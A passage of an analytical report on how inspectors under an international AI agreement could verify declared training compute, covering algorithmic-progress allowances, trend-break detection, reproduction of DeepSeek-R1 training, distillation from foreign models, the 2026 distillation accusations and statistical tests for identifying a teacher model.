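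The comparison is therefore most useful soon after a capability appears. Even then, the trend alone is too small an allowance for several real models. Qwen3-30B-A3B would have had a discrepancy of about 10 against Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier. Over that period, the allowance is 2 at a yearly rate of 3, about 3 at a rate of 6 and 13 at a rate of 60, so Alibaba would have avoided suspicion only at the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3 had a discrepancy of more than 11 against Llama 3.1 405B after only five months, when even a rate of 60 allows just 5.5. No sensible yearly rate could account for the discrepancy between Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were released a week apart.

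In such cases the reference model was probably inefficient, or the new one unusually good, or both. An inspector has to allow for this on top of the trend. In Mertens and colleagues' data, about one in ten honestly reported models had at least a sixfold advantage of this kind. If the trend is sixfold a year, the total allowance after six months is about 15-fold, though a score based on several benchmarks should reduce it.

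Concealment could also inflate the allowance. Scher's method picks out the model with the lowest compute at each score, so a figure that is too low strongly affects the result. An early version of his analysis produced a rate of about 200 times a year because Epoch's database had incorrect estimates for a couple of models. Scher found and corrected these errors. Under an agreement, an inspector who accepted a falsely low declaration would likewise record rapid algorithmic progress and make a larger allowance for the next model.

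## Can a sudden jump be traced to hidden compute rather than a new method?

An inspector who finds a discrepancy too large for any reasonable allowance still has to work out the cause. The same problem arises when a state's models have improved at a steady pace for years and then start to improve faster. The state may have used undeclared compute, or its engineers may have found a better method. They may also have distilled a foreign model, a possibility that requires separate tests.

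### Noticing a break in the trend

Ho and colleagues tested whether they could detect an acceleration in AI progress from capability scores. They simulated benchmark results for models whose capability rose at a steady rate until a chosen date, then two, four or eight times as fast. A program fitted two connected straight lines to the capability of the best models over time, and reported an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

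With moderate random scatter in the data, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. It detected larger accelerations hardly any sooner. Scatter affected detection time much more, and an eightfold increase in scatter made detection take about four times as long.

The program also raised many false alarms. When the researchers generated data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the scatter and the period observed. They recommend it only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. If a verifier monitored ten states and only one had sped up, the program would, at the average rate, also flag three or four of the other nine. Monitoring a single state would probably be harder, because the simulations assumed dozens of new models a year.

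On real scores from 2023 onwards, the program placed a break in April 2024. The capability of the best models had been rising by 0.352 a year and then rose by 0.689 a year, 1.95 times as fast. This was just under the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set, so it would not have counted as an alarm. The break came several months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But reasoning models set all the later records and probably account for much of the steeper slope.

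A verifier could easily have mistaken this for hidden compute. After a year at the new pace, the best models would have been 0.337 above the old trend. With k = 0.168, that gap corresponds to exp(0.337 / 0.168), or 7.4 times the expected compute, and the other values of k give 5 to 17 times. Developers who truthfully declared compute in line with the old trend would have appeared to be hiding most of what they used. Yet teaching a model to reason could take very little compute. DeepSeek's published settings imply that the main phase of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 0.2% of V3's pre-training.

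Several companies in more than one country sped up at about the same time, which would have pointed to a new method. Methods can spread within months, whereas hidden compute would have required all of these companies to start cheating together. An inspector has no such clue when one state pulls ahead alone.

### Reading the design from the weights

If the developer has published the weights, the inspector can look for the new method in the model itself. V3's files, for example, show the mixture-of-experts structure and other features that Epoch AI credited for its lead over Llama 3 70B. Epoch also noted that many of these features were not new. DeepSeek had described its attention method in a paper on V2 about six months before V3 came out, and had reported experiments in which it beat the usual alternatives. Epoch was unsure how far to trust those experiments, but a dated record still helps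 a developer's case, because a state that made up an excuse after an inspector became suspicious would have no earlier papers to support it.

The inspector still has to work out how much compute each feature saves, which the weights do not show. In their worked example, Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models with a twofold saving, but V3's discrepancy against Llama 3.1 405B was more than elevenfold. Most of that gap must have come from other improvements, better data or inefficiency on Meta's part.

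Much of a method can be missing from a model's weights, as DeepSeek's next generation shows. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three main changes: an attention system that compresses earlier text, extra connections that carry information between layers, and Muon, a different rule for adjusting the parameters during training. An inspector can find the first two in the weights because they need parameters of their own. Muon changes the parameters' values but not their number or arrangement, so the model's layout doesn't reveal it. The layout also doesn't reveal the training text, which DeepSeek says is higher in quality than V3's and more than twice as large, at over 32 trillion tokens.

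The attention system, V4's most conspicuous change, explains little about how V4 became more capable. It mainly reduces the compute needed to process very long texts. With a million tokens of text in view, V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, needs only 27% as much computation for each new token as the earlier V3.2. Training started on passages of about 4,000 tokens, where attention takes up much less of the compute, and moved to longer ones in stages. An inspector therefore has to ask whether a new feature saves compute during training or only when people use the model.

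Some of the work that went into post-training also can't be seen in the final weights. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Someone with only that last model could not tell how much compute training the specialists took.

### Comparing knowledge with skills

A model's strengths and weaknesses are another clue. Li, who used obscure factual questions to estimate model size, also found that among models of the same size, scores on those questions barely changed over time, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Better methods have evidently improved reasoning far more than memory.

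If a new model reasons much better than its predecessor but knows no more facts, the improvement probably came from post-training. If it also knows many more obscure facts, the developer probably trained a larger model or used more text, either of which would usually take more compute.

DeepSeek's own comparison of its base models, before post-training, shows how well this works:

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
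|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

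The compute figure for V3.2 is the estimate that Scher and Shah used for its experimental version. The other two come from the standard formula and DeepSeek's token counts.

As expected, V4-Pro scores about twice as high as V3.2 on the factual tests, but only 4 points higher in mathematics and lower in programming. An inspector would correctly infer from these scores that V4-Pro is a much larger model.

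V4-Flash is a problem for the test because it did slightly better than V3.2 on both factual tests, despite having less than half as many parameters and taking about a third less compute to train. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private, an inspector might have concluded that V4-Flash was at least as large as V3.2 and that its declared compute was too low. Its larger and better training set is a more likely explanation for the scores, especially as DeepSeek says it expanded its multilingual text to capture more obscure knowledge.

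A more basic limitation is that the test separates pre-training from post-training, not declared compute from hidden compute. If a state concealed an enormous reinforcement-learning run, its model would show better reasoning and unchanged knowledge, just as it would if the state had found a better method. A developer could also make a large model look small by training it to decline obscure questions. Li found that refusals can lower a model's factual score by tens of percentage points.

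Li's questions can also help show whether there was a new pre-training run. For each pair of models, Li took the obscure questions that both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Models trained independently almost never did, while versions built on the same base did in 30% to 55% of cases. The figure was 23% for DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1 and 33% for V3.1 and V3.2, which suggests that DeepSeek had kept training the same base. It was below 10% for each update from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, as if OpenAI had trained a new model each time.

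If the old and new models share a base, the inspector can concentrate on the training added since the earlier declaration; otherwise, there may be a whole pre-training run to account for. The evidence is limited, though, because each comparison used between 7 and 71 questions. Li also warns that the method can't distinguish a new run from heavy changes to an old base.

### Repeating the training

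An inspector can also follow the developer's published recipe and see whether it produces the claimed improvement. Researchers did something similar with R1 in early 2025. DeepSeek had published the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, the model's weights and the code for running it. But it did not release the training data or the full settings, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the attempts to reproduce R1.

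R1's reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that score above their average. DeepSeek also applied this method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba that is small enough for other groups to train. The resulting model scored 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, started from the same Qwen model and scored only 30% with the basic recipe. Other groups had similar trouble, and the paper suggests that the R1 paper may have left out critical details. After several changes of its own, DAPO reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. The last change, dropping problems that the model always solved or never solved, added 8 points. When every attempt at a problem gets the same mark, none is above average, so the model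 learns nothing from that problem.

If an inspector had stopped after the first attempt, the recipe would have seemed unable to explain DeepSeek's result, and the missing 17 points might have looked like evidence of hidden compute. The later score shows that better settings could close the gap without more training steps, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek used the same improvements. The team published its results eight weeks after R1's release.

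*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also started from Qwen2.5-32B and beat DeepSeek's result with a different algorithm and a tenth of the training steps. But it used 8,192 answers in each step, or about 9.8 million over 1,200 steps. DeepSeek used 512 answers per step for R1-Zero. If DeepSeek did the same for the smaller 32B model, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used about 1.6 times as many answers in total. Its algorithm also had to train a second network to predict how well the first was doing. It may therefore have used more compute than DeepSeek, so an inspector should compare FLOP instead of steps.

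Both groups also started from a base model that somebody else had trained. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried this kind of training on ten base models from several families and found that the Qwen2.5 models could already reflect on their own answers before any reinforcement learning, so results from Qwen may not carry over to other models. Repeating only the last stage of training also doesn't show how much compute went into the base model.

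Many of the other reproductions can't help an inspector, because they trained on answers written by R1. One of them, Light-R1, scored 73% on AIME 2024, about the same as a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. These projects would have worked just as well if DeepSeek had used a hundred times the compute it declared for R1. To test a developer's explanation, an inspector has to repeat the training without using the finished model.

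The reproductions also used far smaller models than R1. The saving from a new method can grow with scale, as it did for the Transformer, so a small test could make a truthful report of a large saving look exaggerated. Tests at several sizes would show whether the saving grows, but the inspector would still have to guess how large it becomes at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Waiting for rivals to catch up

If a new method caused the jump, other developers should eventually get similar results with similar compute. OpenAI did not publish the details of o1's training, so an inspector could not have repeated that training in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek matched o1's performance with a method it at least partly published. Independent groups had reproduced a small version of that method by March 2025.

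This is good evidence that a new method can produce such a jump without a large increase in compute. But it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used. Epoch very roughly guessed that it was ten times R1's. Under an agreement, a developer in OpenAI's position could have declared only a tenth of its compute and pointed to R1 as proof that this was enough.

If rivals fail to catch up, that is also weak evidence of hidden compute. They may lack the right details, as DAPO's team did in its first attempt, or they may have reproduced the result without announcing it. An inspector who waits for a clear answer also gives a cheating state several more months to train and use its model.

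### A method the state refuses to disclose

The quickest test is to ask the developer for an explanation. Two settings that DeepSeek disclosed were enough to correct Epoch's hundredfold overestimate for R1-Zero. Under an agreement, a developer could give inspectors such details in confidence, along with its code and records of its earlier experiments. The inspectors would then need to re-run part of the work on machines that both sides trust, because a developer that lied about its compute could also lie about its settings.

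The hardest case is a state that has found a method that cuts compute tenfold but won't disclose it. The method might be worth billions of dollars or give the state a military advantage, and inspectors might leak it to a rival. A cheating state would also refuse, because it has no method to show.

How much an inspector can learn from a refusal depends on how often honest states would refuse. As an invented example, suppose the inspector initially considers cheating and a secret method equally likely, and expects 90% of cheating states to refuse. If 60% of honest states with a valuable secret would also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of cheating only from 50% to 60%. If the agreement protected secrets so well that only 10% of honest states would refuse, a refusal would raise it to 90%. Inspectors would therefore learn more from a refusal if states trusted them with secrets.

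The state might also be able to prove the compute saving without explaining the method. It could train a model in a sealed data centre while inspectors measured the compute, and then let them test the result. The inspectors would have to check that the state had not brought in parameters it had already trained, or text written by a stronger model, which would be difficult if the state also kept its data secret. If the method works better at larger scales, a small demonstration will also understate the saving, and a convincing one might take as much compute as the original run.

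Inspectors could instead account for the state's chip-hours without needing to know its training method, but they can do this only at sites they know about. An honest state with a secret method could still look the same as one with a hidden data centre, perhaps until someone else discovered the method.

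## How much capability can be taken from a foreign model by distillation?

A state can have a surprisingly strong model without a hidden data centre or a secret method if its developer trained the model on a stronger foreign model's answers. Even an honest declaration by that developer would not include the compute used to train the foreign model, because a company in another country used it. An inspector therefore needs to know how much capability a model can gain this way, and in which subjects.

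### Learning from text alone

Customers of a closed model see only its text, and not the probability it gives to each possible next token, but text is enough for the simplest kind of distillation:

1. Write a large set of questions or tasks.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, with as much of the reasoning as the seller reveals.
3. Throw away answers that are wrong or badly written.
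4. Train the student to predict the saved answers token by token, just as it learned to predict ordinary text.

Distillation takes little compute because the teacher's developer has already done the trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and get one score for all of them, whereas a student model that learns by copying a good answer is corrected at every token.

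In other methods, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades them or gives advice. These methods also need only text from the teacher.

### R1 and its students

*DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and another on 804,745 samples from the project that produced R1. About three-quarters of the samples were worked solutions to reasoning problems.

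| Test (% correct) | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, distilled | R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 16.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 38.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 65.0 |

The distilled copy scored higher on all four tests, with a 26-point lead on AIME. DAPO's improvements to reinforcement learning later brought the same base model to only 50% on AIME, so a better recipe would not have closed that gap. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on its distilled models, although it expected that doing so could raise their scores substantially.

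The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. By the standard formula, that took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If Alibaba trained the 32B base model on as much text as its 72B model, the base model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so distillation added less than 0.1% to the student's training compute.

The student scored far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME but slightly below it on GPQA, so an inspector who judged it by AIME alone would overrate it. The contrast is stronger for the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 28.9% on AIME, well above Sonnet, and 33.8% on GPQA, about half of Sonnet's score.

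### How much other students gained

Experiments in 2026 with newer teachers produced anything from a gain of 54 points to no gain at all.

| Student | Teacher | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.2-chat | AIME 2024 | 24.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.2-chat | GPQA Diamond | 35.7 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.4 mini | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.4 mini | MATH | 1.0 | 14.8 |
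| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 67.8 |

The Qwen3-4B results come from *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), in which the student learned from text alone. With the best method, the student gained 21 to 41 points on four mathematics contests but less than 2 points on tests of science, medicine and following instructions. Another method gained only 2 to 7 points on the same contests with the same teacher. The researchers ran the student in a mode that skips long reasoning, so the training may partly have brought out ability it already had.

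*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Meta model on worked answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. So low a starting score suggests that the untrained model often failed to give its answer in the expected form, so some of the gain may come from learning the format. On the harder MATH test, the model scored between 12% and 16% after training on the worked answers, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers without the working. Summaries of the teacher model's reasoning also helped, though less than the full reasoning, so a seller that shows only summaries makes distillation harder but does not prevent it.

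In *DistillGuard* (2026), an already capable student gained almost nothing from a somewhat larger teacher in the same family. When the researchers removed the teacher's reasoning and trained the student on final answers alone, its mathematics score fell from 68.4% to 31.4%. A teacher evidently helps little unless it can do something the student can't and shows the reasoning behind its answers.

Gains can also extend beyond mathematics. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students with 4 and 9 billion parameters consulted a closed adviser model during training and then worked without it. They gained 5 and 10 points on a test of command-line tasks and 4 to 5 points on a test of software engineering. In the study's own test environment, students that only imitated the adviser's responses scored 4.4 points lower than students that learned from their own attempts.

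Some benchmark gains may not reflect ability at all. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that teachers that had learned benchmark material passed this knowledge to their students, even when the teachers' output consisted of sequences of numbers. A developer could therefore keep test questions out of its own data and still get inflated scores because the teacher had seen them.

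Because these results vary so much, an inspector can't apply a single allowance for distillation. But distillation could make a compute estimate far too high, because its biggest gains are in reasoning. Epoch AI estimated that the arrival of reasoning improved scores on some benchmarks as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. If a student model got most of that improvement from a teacher, an inspector using those benchmarks could estimate the student's compute at nearly ten times its true value.

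### The accusations of 2026

The experiments show what distillation can do under controlled conditions. Almost all the evidence about its use by real developers comes from the American government and the American companies whose models were distilled.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had traced the traffic through network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, help from other companies. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

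In April, a White House memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, blamed distillation on foreign entities "principally based in China", the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios said the distilled models appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, but rested on "fragile foundations". The law and national security publication Lawfare welcomed the quick response but found the promised measures underwhelming.

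In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The count was much higher by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

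| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
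| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

In a joint advisory, also from September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named five of these seven companies and added StepFun. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models.

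One of the 18 was Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced model on general sale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that Kratsios had already accused Moonshot in July of distilling it. According to SecureWorld, the advisory says Moonshot used Fable's outputs to train Kimi K3. The charge matters to an inspector because a stronger teacher can explain a stronger student. But Anthropic's September report doesn't confirm it. Its account of Moonshot names the less advanced Claude Opus, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up.

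### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

Anthropic counts exchanges, not tokens, so the amount of text depends on their length. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 16 million exchanges in the February report come to 32 billion tokens, equal to about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek-V3 trained on. The five counts in the September report add up to about 190 million exchanges, or 380 billion tokens on the same assumption.

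Exchanges may have been longer than that, since worked solutions and programming sessions use many tokens. The table below also gives totals at 5,355 tokens per exchange, the average length of the samples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1.

| Source of the text | Exchanges or samples | Tokens at 2,000 each | Share of V3's total | Tokens at 5,355 each | Share of V3's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
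| February report, three companies | 16 million | 32 billion | 0.2% | 86 billion | 0.6% |
| September report, five companies | 190 million | 380 billion | 2.6% | 1.0 trillion | 6.9% |
| Alibaba alone | 151 million | 302 billion | 2.0% | 809 billion | 5.5% |
| R1's students | 0.8 million | – | – | 4.3 billion | 0.03% |

These totals overstate the amount of data any one model could have learned from. The traffic came from several companies, and Anthropic says Alibaba used its share for three successive versions of Qwen. Much of the traffic also served purposes other than producing new training text. Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as its own model's work, and kept at least some of those replies for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software.

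On the other hand, the counts cover only Claude, and only what Anthropic detected. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and those conversations would not show up as SenseTime's traffic.

### What so little text can explain

A share of 0.2% can matter, since the models distilled from R1 improved greatly with 0.03%. Even at 2,000 tokens per exchange, the February total is more than seven times the size of their training set. That is easily enough text to change how well a model reasons, writes programs or uses tools, and Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on those abilities.

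DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report amount to less than a fifth of the number of samples that R1's students used, and some of them asked Claude to grade answers or to rewrite politically sensitive ones. This traffic might have improved a model in a few areas, but it could hardly explain a model whose performance in every subject seemed to require ten times its declared compute.

Distillation on this scale also can't replace pre-training. R1's 32B student already had the knowledge and language ability it gained from Alibaba's pre-training on trillions of tokens. Qwen3-4B's science score hardly changed, while its mathematics scores rose sharply. So if a state's model can recall far more obscure facts than its declared compute would suggest, distillation on a few billion tokens from a foreign teacher is a poor explanation. The exception is a developer that starts from a foreign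 base model with open weights, since it has no pre-training of its own to declare for that model. DeepSeek did this when it built two of R1's six published students on Meta's Llama models.

A student usually remains weaker than its teacher, as the 32B model did on all four tests. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that progress beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If a new model is clearly better than every foreign model its developer could have had access to, distillation can explain only part of its ability. The teacher's ability is not a strict limit, because a developer can distil first and then use reinforcement learning to surpass the teacher.

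An inspector who allows for a sixtyfold yearly fall in required compute and then adds an allowance for distillation may also count some of the same gain twice. Anthropic argues that outsiders have mistaken gains from distillation for Chinese innovation. To the extent that this is true, high estimates of catch-up progress like this one already include some of the effect of distillation.

### Replies and doubts

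China's embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang described the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, The Next Web reported. The commerce ministry's defence, that distillation is common practice, is partly correct. Anthropic says leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, though it objects to competitors distilling its models covertly and against its terms.

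Some in the United States doubt that this line is so clear. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and pointed to Anthropic's own copyright settlement. CyberScoop noted that writers, artists and publishers are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. These are reasonable objections to calling distillation theft, but they make little difference to an inspector, because a student model gains just as much capability from a teacher model whether or not the student's developer had permission.

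A more relevant objection is that nobody has measured how much the Chinese models gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its report gives no figures. A direct test would compare versions of a model such as Kimi K3 trained with and without Claude's outputs, but only the model's developer could easily run it.

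Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". It cites Anthropic's report and OpenAI's statement to a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. This evidence makes it likely that distillation contributed something. It doesn't support the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, because it doesn't show what their models could do without distillation.

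The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies, campaigns for export controls, and uses the distillation reports to argue that the controls work. Outsiders can't check its logs, but the reports are specific enough that the accused companies could dispute particular figures.

### A secret teacher at home

If an agreement limits only a state's own training, distillation from a foreign model is an innocent explanation for a model that is unusually strong for its compute. But distillation from an undeclared domestic model would make it look equally strong.

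R1's students show that a student's training run can be far smaller than its teacher's. If DeepSeek had kept V3 and R1 secret and released only the 32B student, it could truthfully have declared about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for its own work on the student. V3's pre-training alone took more than 1,000 times as much. A rule that also counted the compute for producing synthetic data would still have missed nearly all the compute behind the teacher. DeepSeek reports 5,000 H800 hours for creating its fine-tuning data, compared with about 2.9 million for V3 and R1 together.

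The hidden and declared sites would not need a network connection between them, because the training text would fit on a memory stick. At roughly four characters per token, the 4.3 billion tokens that trained the students take up about 17 gigabytes. Inspectors could account for every chip-hour at the declared site and find nothing wrong. To detect the violation, they would have to find out where the training text came from.

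The developer's own explanation may not help, because developers have reasons to lie about the teacher whether or not they broke the treaty. A company that distilled Claude may deny it to avoid sanctions or a lawsuit, which leaves an innocent discrepancy unexplained. A company with a secret domestic teacher may falsely claim to have distilled Claude, since breaking a foreign company's terms of service is a much smaller offence than breaking the treaty, and many people would believe the claim after the accusations of 2026.

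Anthropic's records could only partly test such a confession. Heavy traffic from the company before the model's release would make the confession plausible, but the company might also have used a secret teacher. If the records showed no traffic, the company could say that it bought the text from a reseller, as Anthropic believes SenseTime did.

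## Can outsiders prove that a model was distilled, and from which teacher?

A developer that says it distilled a foreign model may be telling the truth or hiding a secret domestic teacher, so an inspector has to test the claim. An honest state stays under suspicion if the test misses the foreign teacher. A cheating state may be wrongly cleared if the test detects a foreign teacher that contributed little to the model.

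How far an inspector can check the evidence depends on who holds it:

| Evidence | Who holds it | Could a rival state or neutral inspector check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives another company's name as its own | Anyone who can use the model | Yes, by asking the same questions |
| Similar wording and answer habits | Anyone who can use both models | Yes, while both are available |
| The probabilities the student gives to the teacher's text | Anyone with the student's weights and an earlier version of it | Yes for open weights, otherwise only with the developer's help |
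| Traces of a watermark | The teacher company, which has the key | Only with the key or through the company |
| Access records | The teacher company | Only if the company opens them |

### Wrong names and favourite numbers

Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. Distilling ChatGPT could cause this, but so could the many answers from OpenAI's models already in V3's web data. Using a wrong name as evidence of distillation has no known error rate, and a developer can prevent wrong names by filtering rivals' names out of the training data.

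The answer may also come from the other model itself, if the seller secretly forwards requests to it. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a cheap test for such substitutions. Bruckner repeatedly asked 165 models to name a random number, colour, city and so on, in four languages. Their choices were far from random. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max picked 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. The test compares how often two models give each answer and scores the difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When the cut-off is set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejects 7.3% of genuine matches and accepts 7.3% of false ones.

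Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, gave answers that were only 0.141 away from those of an open Qwen model. Two sets of answers from a single model are typically 0.140 apart, so the match suggests that the two models share weights. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not as proof of deception.

The test is much less useful for identifying a teacher. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family in 59.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% by chance. But a family here means models with a common ancestor, not a teacher and its students. Later training can also change the habits. An Nvidia model built on Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the first tokens of answers from R1's students with those from V3, R1's base model. The students did not clearly stand out from other Chinese models (p = 0.13,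 meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 13% of the time). With only 13 models, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

### Resemblance in longer texts

Longer texts contain more clues. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had five AI models guess which developer's model wrote each of a large set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The three best guessers, two from Anthropic and one from Google, were right at least about 98% of the time for texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts by eight other developers' models, they were right only 12% to 35% of the time.

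All three attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, had correctly attributed 93% and 77% of the texts by the two Kimi releases before K3 to Moonshot. This change is consistent with the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude to train K3.

A guesser that doesn't know a model tends to fall back on a famous name, which could also explain why the guessers named Claude. Desai and colleagues examined the reasons the guessers gave. For most open models mistaken for Claude, those reasons included few of Claude's distinctive traits. For K3 and GLM-5.3, all three guessers cited the dry wit they also found in Claude's writing, and Google's model also cited Claude's habit of putting spaces around dashes. This makes a real resemblance more likely, but K3 could have learned some of it from Claude's writing on the web.

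Outsiders also can't tell from style which Claude model was the teacher. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It could not determine whether K3 learned from Claude Fable 5, as the American agencies say, or from Claude Opus, the model Anthropic named.

### Statistical tests for a teacher

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed a test called SCOUT, which needs only text from the student and the possible teachers:

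1. Give the student and every candidate teacher the same questions.
2. Replace each word in the answers with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and count the sequences of three to five.
3. Discard the sequences that all candidates use at similar rates.
4. Measure the student's distance from each candidate, subtract the average distance of the other candidates from that candidate, and divide by the spread of those distances.
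5. Name the candidate with the lowest result if it beats the runner-up by a set margin. Otherwise name nobody.

The fourth step prevents a candidate with a very ordinary style from looking like everybody's teacher.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use the student's token probabilities and an earlier version of the student. They measure each model's loss on a candidate teacher's text, which is lower the better the model predicts it:

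score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student

The teacher should be the candidate whose text has become the most predictable to the student since the student's earlier version. When the researchers knew that one of four candidates was the teacher, this method picked correctly for all 19 of their students. It also picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven of the public R1-distilled models they tested.

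An inspector usually has a harder problem, because the true teacher may not be among the candidates. Jang and colleagues ran several tests on two groups of 19 small student models, one trained on mathematics and the other on conversation. They then removed the true teacher from the candidates and counted how often each test identified another model as the teacher.

| Test | Teacher found, mathematics | Teacher found, conversation | False alarms, mathematics | False alarms, conversation |
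|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier test of sentence patterns | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| AI judge (Solar Pro 4) | 15 | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Rawat and colleagues' test | 11 | 13 | 3 | 5 |

SCOUT did best, although its inventors ran the comparison. It raised no false alarms among 19 students, but with so few students, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. SCOUT also identified R1 as the source of all twelve public models that other groups had made by training R1's students further, so the traces can survive later training.

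Removing the true teacher from the candidates simulates the treaty problem well, because an inspector can't query a secret model. If SCOUT identifies no teacher, the student may have had a secret teacher or none at all. Jang and colleagues show that later training can also erase the traces of a foreign teacher, and they warn that failing to detect a teacher does not show that there was none. When the candidates included models closely related to the teacher, picking the right one was much harder. Jang and colleagues leave deliberate evasion to future work.

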